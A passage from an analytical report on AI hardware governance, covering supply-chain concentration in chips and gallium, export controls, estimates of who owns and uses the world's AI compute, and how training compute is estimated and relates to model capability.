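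Geology does not explain this concentration. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of its graphite. Gallium occurs wherever there is aluminium ore, and Akimitsu notes that Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped primary gallium production between 2013 and 2016, when cheaper Chinese supply became available. An investor who builds a new plant has to expect to be undercut too, because the dominant producer can cut its prices until the newcomer gives up. This makes the concentration persistent, but a government could still reduce it over several years by guaranteeing purchases or a minimum price.

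ASML's monopoly has also lasted. Akimitsu cites works from 2021 and 2022 that already described ASML as the only maker of EUV machines. It has dominated immersion DUV, the most advanced kind of DUV lithography, for about two decades, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). There is less evidence on how TSMC's share has changed. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic at 92%, citing the same 2021 report, and Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced production at about 90% in 2025. The definitions differ, but the two figures suggest little has changed.

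Packaging shows why the level and the share need separate tracking. Trackers used by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew nearly fivefold in those two years, yet TSMC's share was still about 90% at the end of 2025. The data on packaging and memory shares cover only one year, which is too short a period to calculate a half-life. Epoch AI's accelerator data go back to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers.

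The accelerator market is probably the least settled part of the chain. Google's sales of its chips to outside customers have given buyers another supplier, and politics is splitting the market by country. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two Chinese designers are set to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreats.

### How close China is to replacing the missing steps

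Export controls deny China EUV machines, so its chipmakers depend on immersion DUV machines. These can print features of the 28-nanometre class in one exposure, and factories can reach 7 nanometres by exposing each layer several times. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026. According to ChinaTechNews, the first are due this year at the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory company CXMT.

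The news surprised people who follow the industry, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7% in a day. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right about the scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

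If those were the only two suppliers, the HHI would be about 9,290, still close to a monopoly. But the small drop in the index understates how much the first five machines matter to an American official trying to limit Chinese chipmaking, because no export control can stop a Chinese factory from buying them. China has made faster progress with other equipment. James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add layers of material.

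EUV is much further off. James reports that China's EUV prototype had produced no chips by August 2026. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source and claimed that 90% of it was Chinese-made. According to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, the light source is three to five years from mass production, and its power and long-term stability remain major obstacles.

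Memory is another gap. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, although Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the source. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei expects its next Ascend accelerator in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Each accelerator needs memory, so the announced date is weak evidence of how many Huawei can make.

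### Why losing supply usually matters more than price

A supplier with a monopoly can raise its price or stop selling. Which threat is worse depends on how much of the product's cost the input accounts for. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, pᵢ the price of input i, and xᵢ the amount of it in each unit. The input's share of cost is

θᵢ = pᵢxᵢ / C

When the price rises slightly, the cost of a unit rises by xᵢ for each extra dollar. A manufacturer that already uses the cheapest mix of inputs can't save anything more, to a first approximation, by changing the mix. Multiplying by pᵢ/C turns this into percentages:

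∂ln C / ∂ln pᵢ = xᵢ × pᵢ / C = θᵢ

A 1% rise in an input's price raises unit cost by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost.

Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make and contains $10 worth of some metal, so θ is 0.1%. If the metal's price doubles, the accelerator costs $10,010. If the price rises tenfold, it costs $10,090, which is less than 1% more. Now suppose the metal has no substitute and 30% of the supply disappears. A manufacturer planning to make a million accelerators a year can make only 700,000 once its stocks run out. A shortage of $3 million worth of metal therefore prevents it from making $3 billion worth of accelerators, or 1/θ = $1,000 worth for each missing dollar of metal.

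A production stoppage would also reduce chip shipments within months. Epoch AI estimates that factories make a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the chip ships and package it about eight weeks before. If TSMC's packaging lines stopped, shipments would begin to fall about two months later.

Akimitsu concludes that the danger across the chain is losing access to inputs rather than paying more for them. Memory is an exception. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. At that share, doubling the price of HBM would raise component costs by about 63%. The three memory makers can therefore do considerable harm just by raising prices, though memory production is far less concentrated than gallium production.

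### The gallium controls of 2023 and 2024

China has tested a chokepoint with gallium. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for gallium exports, and in December 2024 it banned exports to the United States. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027. A separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

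Schnebele's figures for the United States cover the whole period:

| Year | Average import price of gallium metal, per kg | Metal imports, kg | Gallium consumption, kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $432 | 11,400 | 19,700 |
| 2023 | $365 | 11,400 | 17,800 |
| 2024 | $439 | 11,000 | 18,700 |
| 2025 | $580 | 25,000 | 19,000 |

Gallium prices rose by different amounts in different markets. The price within China rose from $240 per kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). International retail prices for high-purity gallium rose most sharply, by over 200% according to Kumar and Kotasthane's *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (2026).

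As the formula predicts, the higher price hardly mattered. The average American import price rose by $215 per kilogram between 2023 and 2025, adding about $4 million a year to the cost of 19,000 kilograms. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that worldwide spending on AI chip components was $52 billion in 2025.

Supply held up as well. Consumption dipped in 2023 but was higher in the year of the ban than in the year before. Kumar and Kotasthane conclude that China failed to gain lasting leverage. They found that American buyers turned to Canadian, Japanese and German suppliers and made more gallium-based wafers at home. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers did fall, from 424,000 kilograms in 2022 to 110,000 in 2025. But China had supplied only about 5% of those imports before the controls, so losing Chinese wafers can't directly explain most of the fall.

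Gallium consumption is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for chip output, since integrated circuits accounted for 73% of American gallium use. AI chip production clearly did not fall, as Epoch AI's estimate of component spending more than doubled from 2024 to 2025. This growth is weak evidence about the ban's effect, because the ban applied only to the United States and TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan.

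The ban probably failed because American companies could still get gallium from scrap, from stocks or from China through other countries. They imported 25,000 kilograms of gallium metal in 2025, while all the primary producers outside China made about 9,000, so at least 16,000 kilograms must have come from these sources. Canada and Germany, two of the main suppliers, have no primary production. Because gallium is a tiny share of their costs, manufacturers can also pay several times the normal price to any middleman who has it, which makes an embargo easier to evade.

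Cutting off every foreign buyer would be a much harsher test. Before the ban, the USGS estimated that stopping all Chinese exports of gallium and germanium, another metal used in electronics, could reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion. *China germanium and gallium ban could lead to $3.4B hole* reports that the agency expected gallium prices to rise by more than 150%. China has never gone that far, so although the embargo against one country leaked, the effect of a complete one is still unknown.

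### What the HHI leaves out

Industrial economists have long warned against inferring a company's power from its market share, and Akimitsu reviews several of their objections. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton (2019) argue that each industry needs its own analysis, because concentration by itself does not establish market power. Carl Shapiro (2019) points out that a market can become concentrated because efficient companies win customers, and that a company with a high share has little power over price if rivals can easily enter the market or its buyers are powerful.

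Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Lee Zhang (2026) defined American product markets narrowly and found that the median HHI fell between 1994 and 2019, although broader measures had suggested rising concentration.

Akimitsu replies that the steps in the chip supply chain have natural boundaries, because a chipmaker that needs an EUV machine cannot use anything else. This argument is largely convincing for the most advanced chips, but Chinese factories can reach 7 nanometres by using DUV machines repeatedly, at greater cost. EUV is therefore a strict chokepoint for the most advanced chips but only an obstacle for somewhat older ones, and its HHI of 10,000 does not reflect this difference.

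Gallium poses a greater problem for this defence. Its HHI is based on actual production, but power over supply also depends on what others could produce if they had to. Schnebele estimates that countries outside China have the capacity to produce 120,000 kilograms a year and use less than a tenth of it. Restarting a fifth of the idle capacity would cover American consumption. Measured by capacity, China's share is 93% and the HHI is about 8,650, which is still very high but accounts for other countries' ability to increase production.

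A separate index for each step also hides the connections between steps. TSMC dominates both advanced fabrication and packaging, so an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would disrupt both at once. ASML buys all its optics from a single company, Carl Zeiss SMT, according to a longform.social commentary on ASML's annual report. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to capture such connections by mapping relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. The map omits private deals, which probably include many of the contracts that determine who gets scarce parts.

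The HHI also doesn't show which step is currently limiting production. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could have obtained more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and other products, but there was almost no packaging or memory left to bid for. Memory was therefore a tighter limit than logic, even though three companies compete to make memory and one company dominates logic.

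### What a concentrated chain lets governments do

The case for governing AI through its hardware comes largely from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. Akimitsu summarises the paper as arguing that compute is unusually governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has an extremely concentrated supply chain. Regulators can find a large data centre, count its chips and stop a particular buyer from getting more, but nobody can track or restrict an algorithm this way once it has been published. Concentration makes regulation easier because a government needs the cooperation of only a handful of companies.

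EUV machines and gallium both have an HHI close to 10,000, but the embargo on EUV machines has held, while the gallium ban leaked within its first year. In August 2026, China still had no chips from its own EUV prototype. An EUV machine is enormous and has one maker, which knows every customer. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists only 535 systems of all types sold that year. Gallium is a metal that traders can store, mix and re-export, and several countries have idle plants that could produce it. A high HHI is therefore only a first filter for judging whether controls would work. It also matters whether the seller can trace the product and how long buyers would need to replace it.

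The HHI does not predict whether a government will use its control. From 2023 to 2026, China moved from licensing gallium exports to banning them for one country and then suspending the ban, while its share of production stayed at about 99%. American rules on chip exports have also changed abruptly. Like infant mortality as an indicator of civil war, the HHI identifies where trouble is possible but not when it will come.

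Control over the chain is also divided. The Netherlands has jurisdiction over EUV machines, Taiwan over most fabrication and packaging, South Korea and the United States over memory, and China over gallium. Any of these countries could interrupt production, but a system for deciding who may buy advanced chips would need several of them to agree. Such a system would also cover only new chips, not the large stock already in data centres.

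How long a chokepoint lasts depends on how quickly substitutes appear, and using it gives the target a reason to build them. After China's controls began, companies announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and the US government gave one American company $29.9 million towards a demonstration plant. Langdao Silex's EUV light source needs three to five years, which would put mass production between 2029 and 2031, and the light source is only one part of an EUV machine. The EUV chokepoint will probably last until about 2030, but a law meant to work for longer shouldn't depend on it, especially since Chinese DUV machines arrived sooner than forecasters expected.

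## Who owns and who uses the world's AI compute

Chokepoints affect who can get new chips, but chipmakers had already sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). No public register lists who has them. Epoch AI makes separate estimates for the companies that own AI chips and the developers that use them, and the leading owners are quite different from the leading users.

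### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Epoch AI estimates the total number of chips sold, mainly from chipmakers' revenue and average prices, and then divides the chips among buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's compute, are harder to assign because they have many buyers.

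Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts have estimated each customer's share. Bloomberg's, for example, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, which Epoch AI converts to about 21% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI also compares the shares with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's spending during a year of rapid AI construction. Epoch AI considers this unlikely and raises its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

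Revenue shares also have to become chip counts, and hyperscalers pay 5–10% less than smaller buyers. Let P be the full price, d the discount and h the hyperscalers' share of the market. The average price is P(1 − hd) and hyperscalers pay P(1 − d), so each of their dollars buys

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With h = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06. Ignoring the discount would understate the hyperscalers' Nvidia chips by about 5%.

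These methods put the five hyperscalers' share at 63% in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Meta held roughly 10%, which leaves about 36% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. If none of those three owns more than Google, the HHI of ownership is between about 1,200 and 1,600, equivalent to six to eight equal-sized owners. Ownership is therefore much less concentrated than the production of advanced chips.

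The estimates are quite uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google's total runs from 4.3 to 5.9 million H100-equivalents. Some of the error is shared by all the owners, because overestimating Nvidia's sales would inflate every customer's holdings. Epoch AI therefore warns that two companies' ranges can overlap even when their order is fairly certain. For the same reason, shares should be more reliable than amounts, but they can still be off by several percentage points. An earlier summary on Epoch AI's Substack put the five hyperscalers' share at about two thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. Rounding may explain part of the difference from the later figures. The rise is similar in both versions, so it is probably more reliable than the share given in either.

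### How Epoch AI estimates use

Use is harder to estimate, because few developers disclose how much compute they have. Epoch AI's figures for December 2025 are:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet and an estimate of DeepMind's part |
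| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet and an estimate of the lab's part |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Analysis of its data centres |

OpenAI's figure has the best support. The company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power into compute by assuming that OpenAI rents Nvidia chips in the same mix that Nvidia sells. After small corrections, 1,950 megawatts at roughly 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less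 well for the end of 2024, when they give 384,000 and 506,000.

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have had reason to distort that figure. Anthropic's capacity would be about three quarters of OpenAI's, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could each explain part of the gap. Epoch AI also estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above one million for Anthropic is plausible.

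The estimate for Google DeepMind involves more guesswork. Epoch AI takes Google's 4.98 million H100-equivalents and assumes that 69% were installed and running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind accounts for 57% of the other half:

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

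Multiplying 3.42 million by 0.46 gives about 1.58 million. Only the cloud split comes from Google. Epoch AI uses a similar method for Meta, assuming that about half of Meta's running chips serve the frontier lab, an assumption it calls "pretty rough". The ranges are so wide that nobody outside the companies can tell whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute at the end of 2025.

### Why owners and users differ

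OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents and owned almost none of them. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Google owned about three times as much compute as DeepMind used, because it also rents chips to outsiders and needs them for products such as search and advertising. Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram.

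Some companies rent compute to their competitors. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about half as much compute as SpaceXAI was using in December. The contract transferred the use of this compute from one frontier developer to another without changing SpaceX's share of ownership.

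It can also be unclear who counts as the user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI may be unable to switch to research. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, which could be up to about 25% higher if they were included. Epoch AI does count the equivalent chips in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them.

### How slowly ownership changes

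OpenAI's 17-fold growth in two years is not directly comparable with the hyperscalers' gain of eight percentage points in seven quarters, because the first measures an amount of compute and the second a share of the world's stock. In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold while the world's stock tripled, so OpenAI's share rose by about half in one year. The hyperscalers' share rose by about an eighth over seven quarters. In percentage points, however, the gains were similar, at roughly four for OpenAI in the year and between four and five a year for the hyperscalers.

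The data do support the limited conclusion that the same five companies kept most of the world's AI compute through a period of enormous growth. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that capacity grew 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the world's stock grew about eightfold in the seven quarters, so roughly seven eighths of the compute in place at the end of 2025 was less than two years old. The five companies therefore kept their majority mainly through recent purchases.

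The hyperscalers' share has been steady because they kept buying most of the new chips. Suppose they own 71 of the world's 100 units of compute, and the stock triples to 300 in a year while they buy only half of the new units. They would then own 71 + 100 = 171 units, or 57%. Their share would have fallen 14 points in one year, nearly twice its rise since early 2024.

Such a change is possible. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, which would make it an owner. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, or about 40% of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025. If outside buyers take a substantial part of these shipments, the ownership figures could shift quickly.

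A series that starts in 2022 also covers only one investment boom. Demand for AI chips rose throughout, and the hyperscalers had large profits to spend on them. The data include no slump that forced heavily indebted cloud companies to sell chips, and no period when investors stopped funding frontier developers. Epoch AI's coverage is weaker before 2023. The forecasts of political instability looked most accurate in the decade their builders used for testing, and the ownership data so far offer only one period to test on.

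### The split between countries

The United States has most of the world's AI compute by every measure. China's share varies more, because the estimates count different things:

| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI chip clusters located in the country | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Compute owned by the country's companies, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% |
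| Compute that has ended up in the country, from customs and production data | Since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's data on clusters and the last from its *Geopolitics of AI*. The newest American figure is higher, at 78% of the compute delivered in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The report explains that the customs method works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Taiwan's exports show where most of them go.

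The 15% and 10% figures for China come from different methods, so the drop between them does not show that its share shrank. Epoch AI's ownership series, which uses one method throughout, does show a decline. But Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, warn that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is hidden.

Smuggling accounts for much of the difference between 5% and 10% for China's share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million, or 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Mismatched trade records are part of the evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from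 Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, according to 何, so its average chip is a little more than half as powerful as the world average. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11% by electrical power, using ownership data that give 5% in H100-equivalents. None of these estimates of location or ownership measures use across borders. Chinese companies reportedly rent American chips in data centres abroad, which export controls still allowed in early 2026.

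### A ceiling on the labs' growth

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI's Josh You uses these data to predict how fast the five developers' compute can grow. They probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the total while their share increases. Once they use nearly all of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

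The five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, 16 million H100-equivalents were running at that time, and the labs used 38% of them. If the delay is six months, only 12 million were running. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta also fall, because they depend on the same delay, and the five labs' share comes to about 47%.

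The essay gives an example based on OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had 15–20% of running compute. Suppose they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's compute triples:

| Years from now | World compute | Two labs' compute | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% |
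| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% |
| 6 | 72,900 | 81,920 | 112% |

The last row is impossible, so the labs' growth has to slow before then. In general, if the labs start with a share s and multiply their compute by a each year while the world multiplies its compute by b, they reach a ceiling c after

ln(c/s) / ln(a/b)

years. Here that is ln(5) / ln(4/3), or 5.6 years. The labs' growth then falls from fourfold to threefold a year. Their compute would double about every seven and a half months instead of every six, which is a noticeable slowdown but nothing like a halt.

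The timing depends on several assumptions:

1. The starting share is 20%. If all five labs grow fourfold from 38%, they reach the limit in about 3.4 years.
2. The labs keep growing a third faster than the world. If they grow only 3.5-fold a year, the two labs in the example need more than ten years. If they grow fourfold and the world 2.5-fold, which is the rate at which new sales have grown since 2024 according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, they need 3.4 years.
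3. Total production does not respond to the labs' demand. In reality the labs' spending helps to pay for new factories and data centres, so their growth may raise the ceiling.
4. The labs can eventually use every chip. They probably can't, because other users have long contracts and China is unlikely to give up its own chips. With a ceiling of 70%, the two labs reach it after 4.4 years.

The third assumption matters most for long-range forecasts. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the labs could no longer increase their share of the world's AI compute, keeping their compute growing fourfold a year would require that spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Josh You thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

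The data so far fit the first half of the prediction. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the combined compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind grew about 4.4-fold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold, although the 2024 figures for Anthropic and DeepMind are very uncertain. Outside forecasts predict that OpenAI and Anthropic will each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would be roughly another quadrupling.

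The second half of the prediction has not yet been tested. A slowdown alone would not confirm it, because the labs could also run short of money or electricity. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 already suggests slower growth in power capacity, perhaps 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. The ceiling would be a convincing explanation only if the labs' share was high when their growth slowed. If their share passed 80% and their compute still quadrupled every year, the prediction would be wrong. The prediction rests on the fact that a share cannot exceed 100%, not on a historical correlation that might break down. However, the plausible dates for the slowdown range from about 2029 to the mid-2030s.

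### What concentrated ownership means for power and oversight

Chip ownership in these years was a poor guide to which company would build the best models. Google was among the largest owners and had a leading lab. Microsoft and Amazon were also among the largest owners, but Epoch AI judges their internal labs to be much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. OpenAI owned almost no chips and still probably used more compute than Meta's frontier lab.

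Owners might still have power over their tenants, because a lab that loses its data centres cannot train or run its models. The labs have reduced this risk by renting from several companies. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon to its suppliers, and Anthropic has added CoreWeave and SpaceX. Owners can also depend on their tenants. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, supplied 65% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026. An owner forcing a lab to change its behaviour by threatening to withdraw compute would be strong evidence that ownership brings power, while a lab moving most of its work to new suppliers without losing capacity would be strong evidence against it.

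*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) makes a similar claim about countries, arguing that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which gives the claim some support. But in May 2026 Epoch AI described open models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind, although China had only about a tenth of the world's compute. This counts against a strong version of the claim. The case that compute decides who leads would be stronger if the gap in quality widened, and weaker if Chinese models caught up without more chips.

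Because ownership is concentrated, a regulator would have few companies to track. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX together own about 78% of the world's AI compute. Tracking individual sites would be much less efficient. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), the largest sites running or under construction in July 2026, more than 60 in all, were equivalent to only about 27% of deployed compute.

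But an owner may know who rents its chips without knowing what those customers are training, so a regulator also needs to watch the main users. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic to the five hyperscalers and SpaceX makes a list of eight companies, which includes the largest owners and the five main frontier developers. All eight are American, so the list is far more useful to the United States government than to any other.

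A short list of companies leaves out a large amount of compute. At the end of 2025, the 29% of compute outside the five hyperscalers came to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what OpenAI used. If the world's compute triples in a year and the hyperscalers' share rises to 80%, the remainder still roughly doubles, to 12 million. Much of it may be in clusters too small for the largest training runs. But if a developer outside the eight companies rented chips from that remainder and trained a frontier model, the short list would miss it, even if measured ownership were as concentrated as before.

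## Training compute as a predictor of capability

A developer outside the eight largest companies could train a frontier model only if it could rent enough chips. The number it needs depends on the model's training compute, which is much smaller than the compute a lab controls because labs also use their chips to run experiments and serve customers. Training compute rises too quickly to be a slow indicator, so forecasters have relied on its growth rate instead. Lawmakers have used training compute itself to decide which models to regulate, assuming that more compute means a more capable model.

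### How fast training compute has grown

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues examined a longer list of models and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010, or about fourfold growth a year. Over five years, the first rate gives growth of about 200,000-fold and the second about 1,000-fold. The 2018 series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program whose training run was so large that Sevilla and colleagues treated it as an outlier.

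Later estimates have stayed close to the 2022 figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, or a doubling every five and a half months. Most of this growth comes from spending on hardware for the largest training run, which has roughly tripled each year. Better chips and longer runs supply the remaining factor of about 1.5. Continuing the trend to 2030 would take a computing cluster costing about $200 billion, so the growth rate depends on investors' willingness to keep tripling their spending.

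### How to estimate the compute of one run

If the hardware is known, the calculation is a multiplication:

C = n × p × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each, u is utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the training program achieves) and t is the time in seconds. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% utilisation. Epoch AI gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds, so

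C = 20,000 × 1.979×10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.776×10⁶ ≈ 1.08×10²⁶ FLOP

The H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. If the developer used 16-bit, with the same utilisation, the total would be 5.4×10²⁵ operations. Somebody who knew the exact number of chips and days, but not the format, could therefore be wrong by a factor of two and put the model on the wrong side of a 10²⁶ threshold.

Another method starts from the model. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by adjusting numbers called parameters. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With N parameters and D tokens,

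C ≈ 6ND

Developers rarely publish N or D for their best models, so outsiders have to guess them from prices and speeds.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders rarely get such figures to check their estimates against. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that people usually overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, as backslashN noted on LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

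Vladimir Nesov revised his published estimates for the Claude Opus 4 models in a reply to backslashN. The bottom row of this table applies the formula to his figures.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (those used for each token) | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute, 6ND | 3.0×10²⁶ | 7.3×10²⁵ |

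The compute estimate fell fourfold although neither input changed by more than a factor of two. If developers train a model with N parameters on k tokens per parameter, then the number of training tokens is D = kN and training compute is C = 6ND = 6kN², so any proportional error in N is squared in C. Nesov revised the guess because of Anthropic's disclosure, so the lower figure does not independently confirm that disclosure.

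Anthropic has not said which of its models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Nesov thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have, and probably Opus 5.5 too. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger.

The disclosure also casts doubt on the estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have grown from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to about 4×10²⁷ by the end of 2026. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. If no other developer has gone higher, growth since Grok 4 has been closer to twofold a year. The twofold figure depends on one outsider's guess about one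 company, though the public estimates behind the 4.6-fold figure are of the kind that turned out too high for Claude.

### What compute has predicted

Training compute has been most reliable as a predictor of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls smoothly as compute (C) rises, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05) when developers choose the model's size well. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

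Predicting what a model can do is harder. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + company + model

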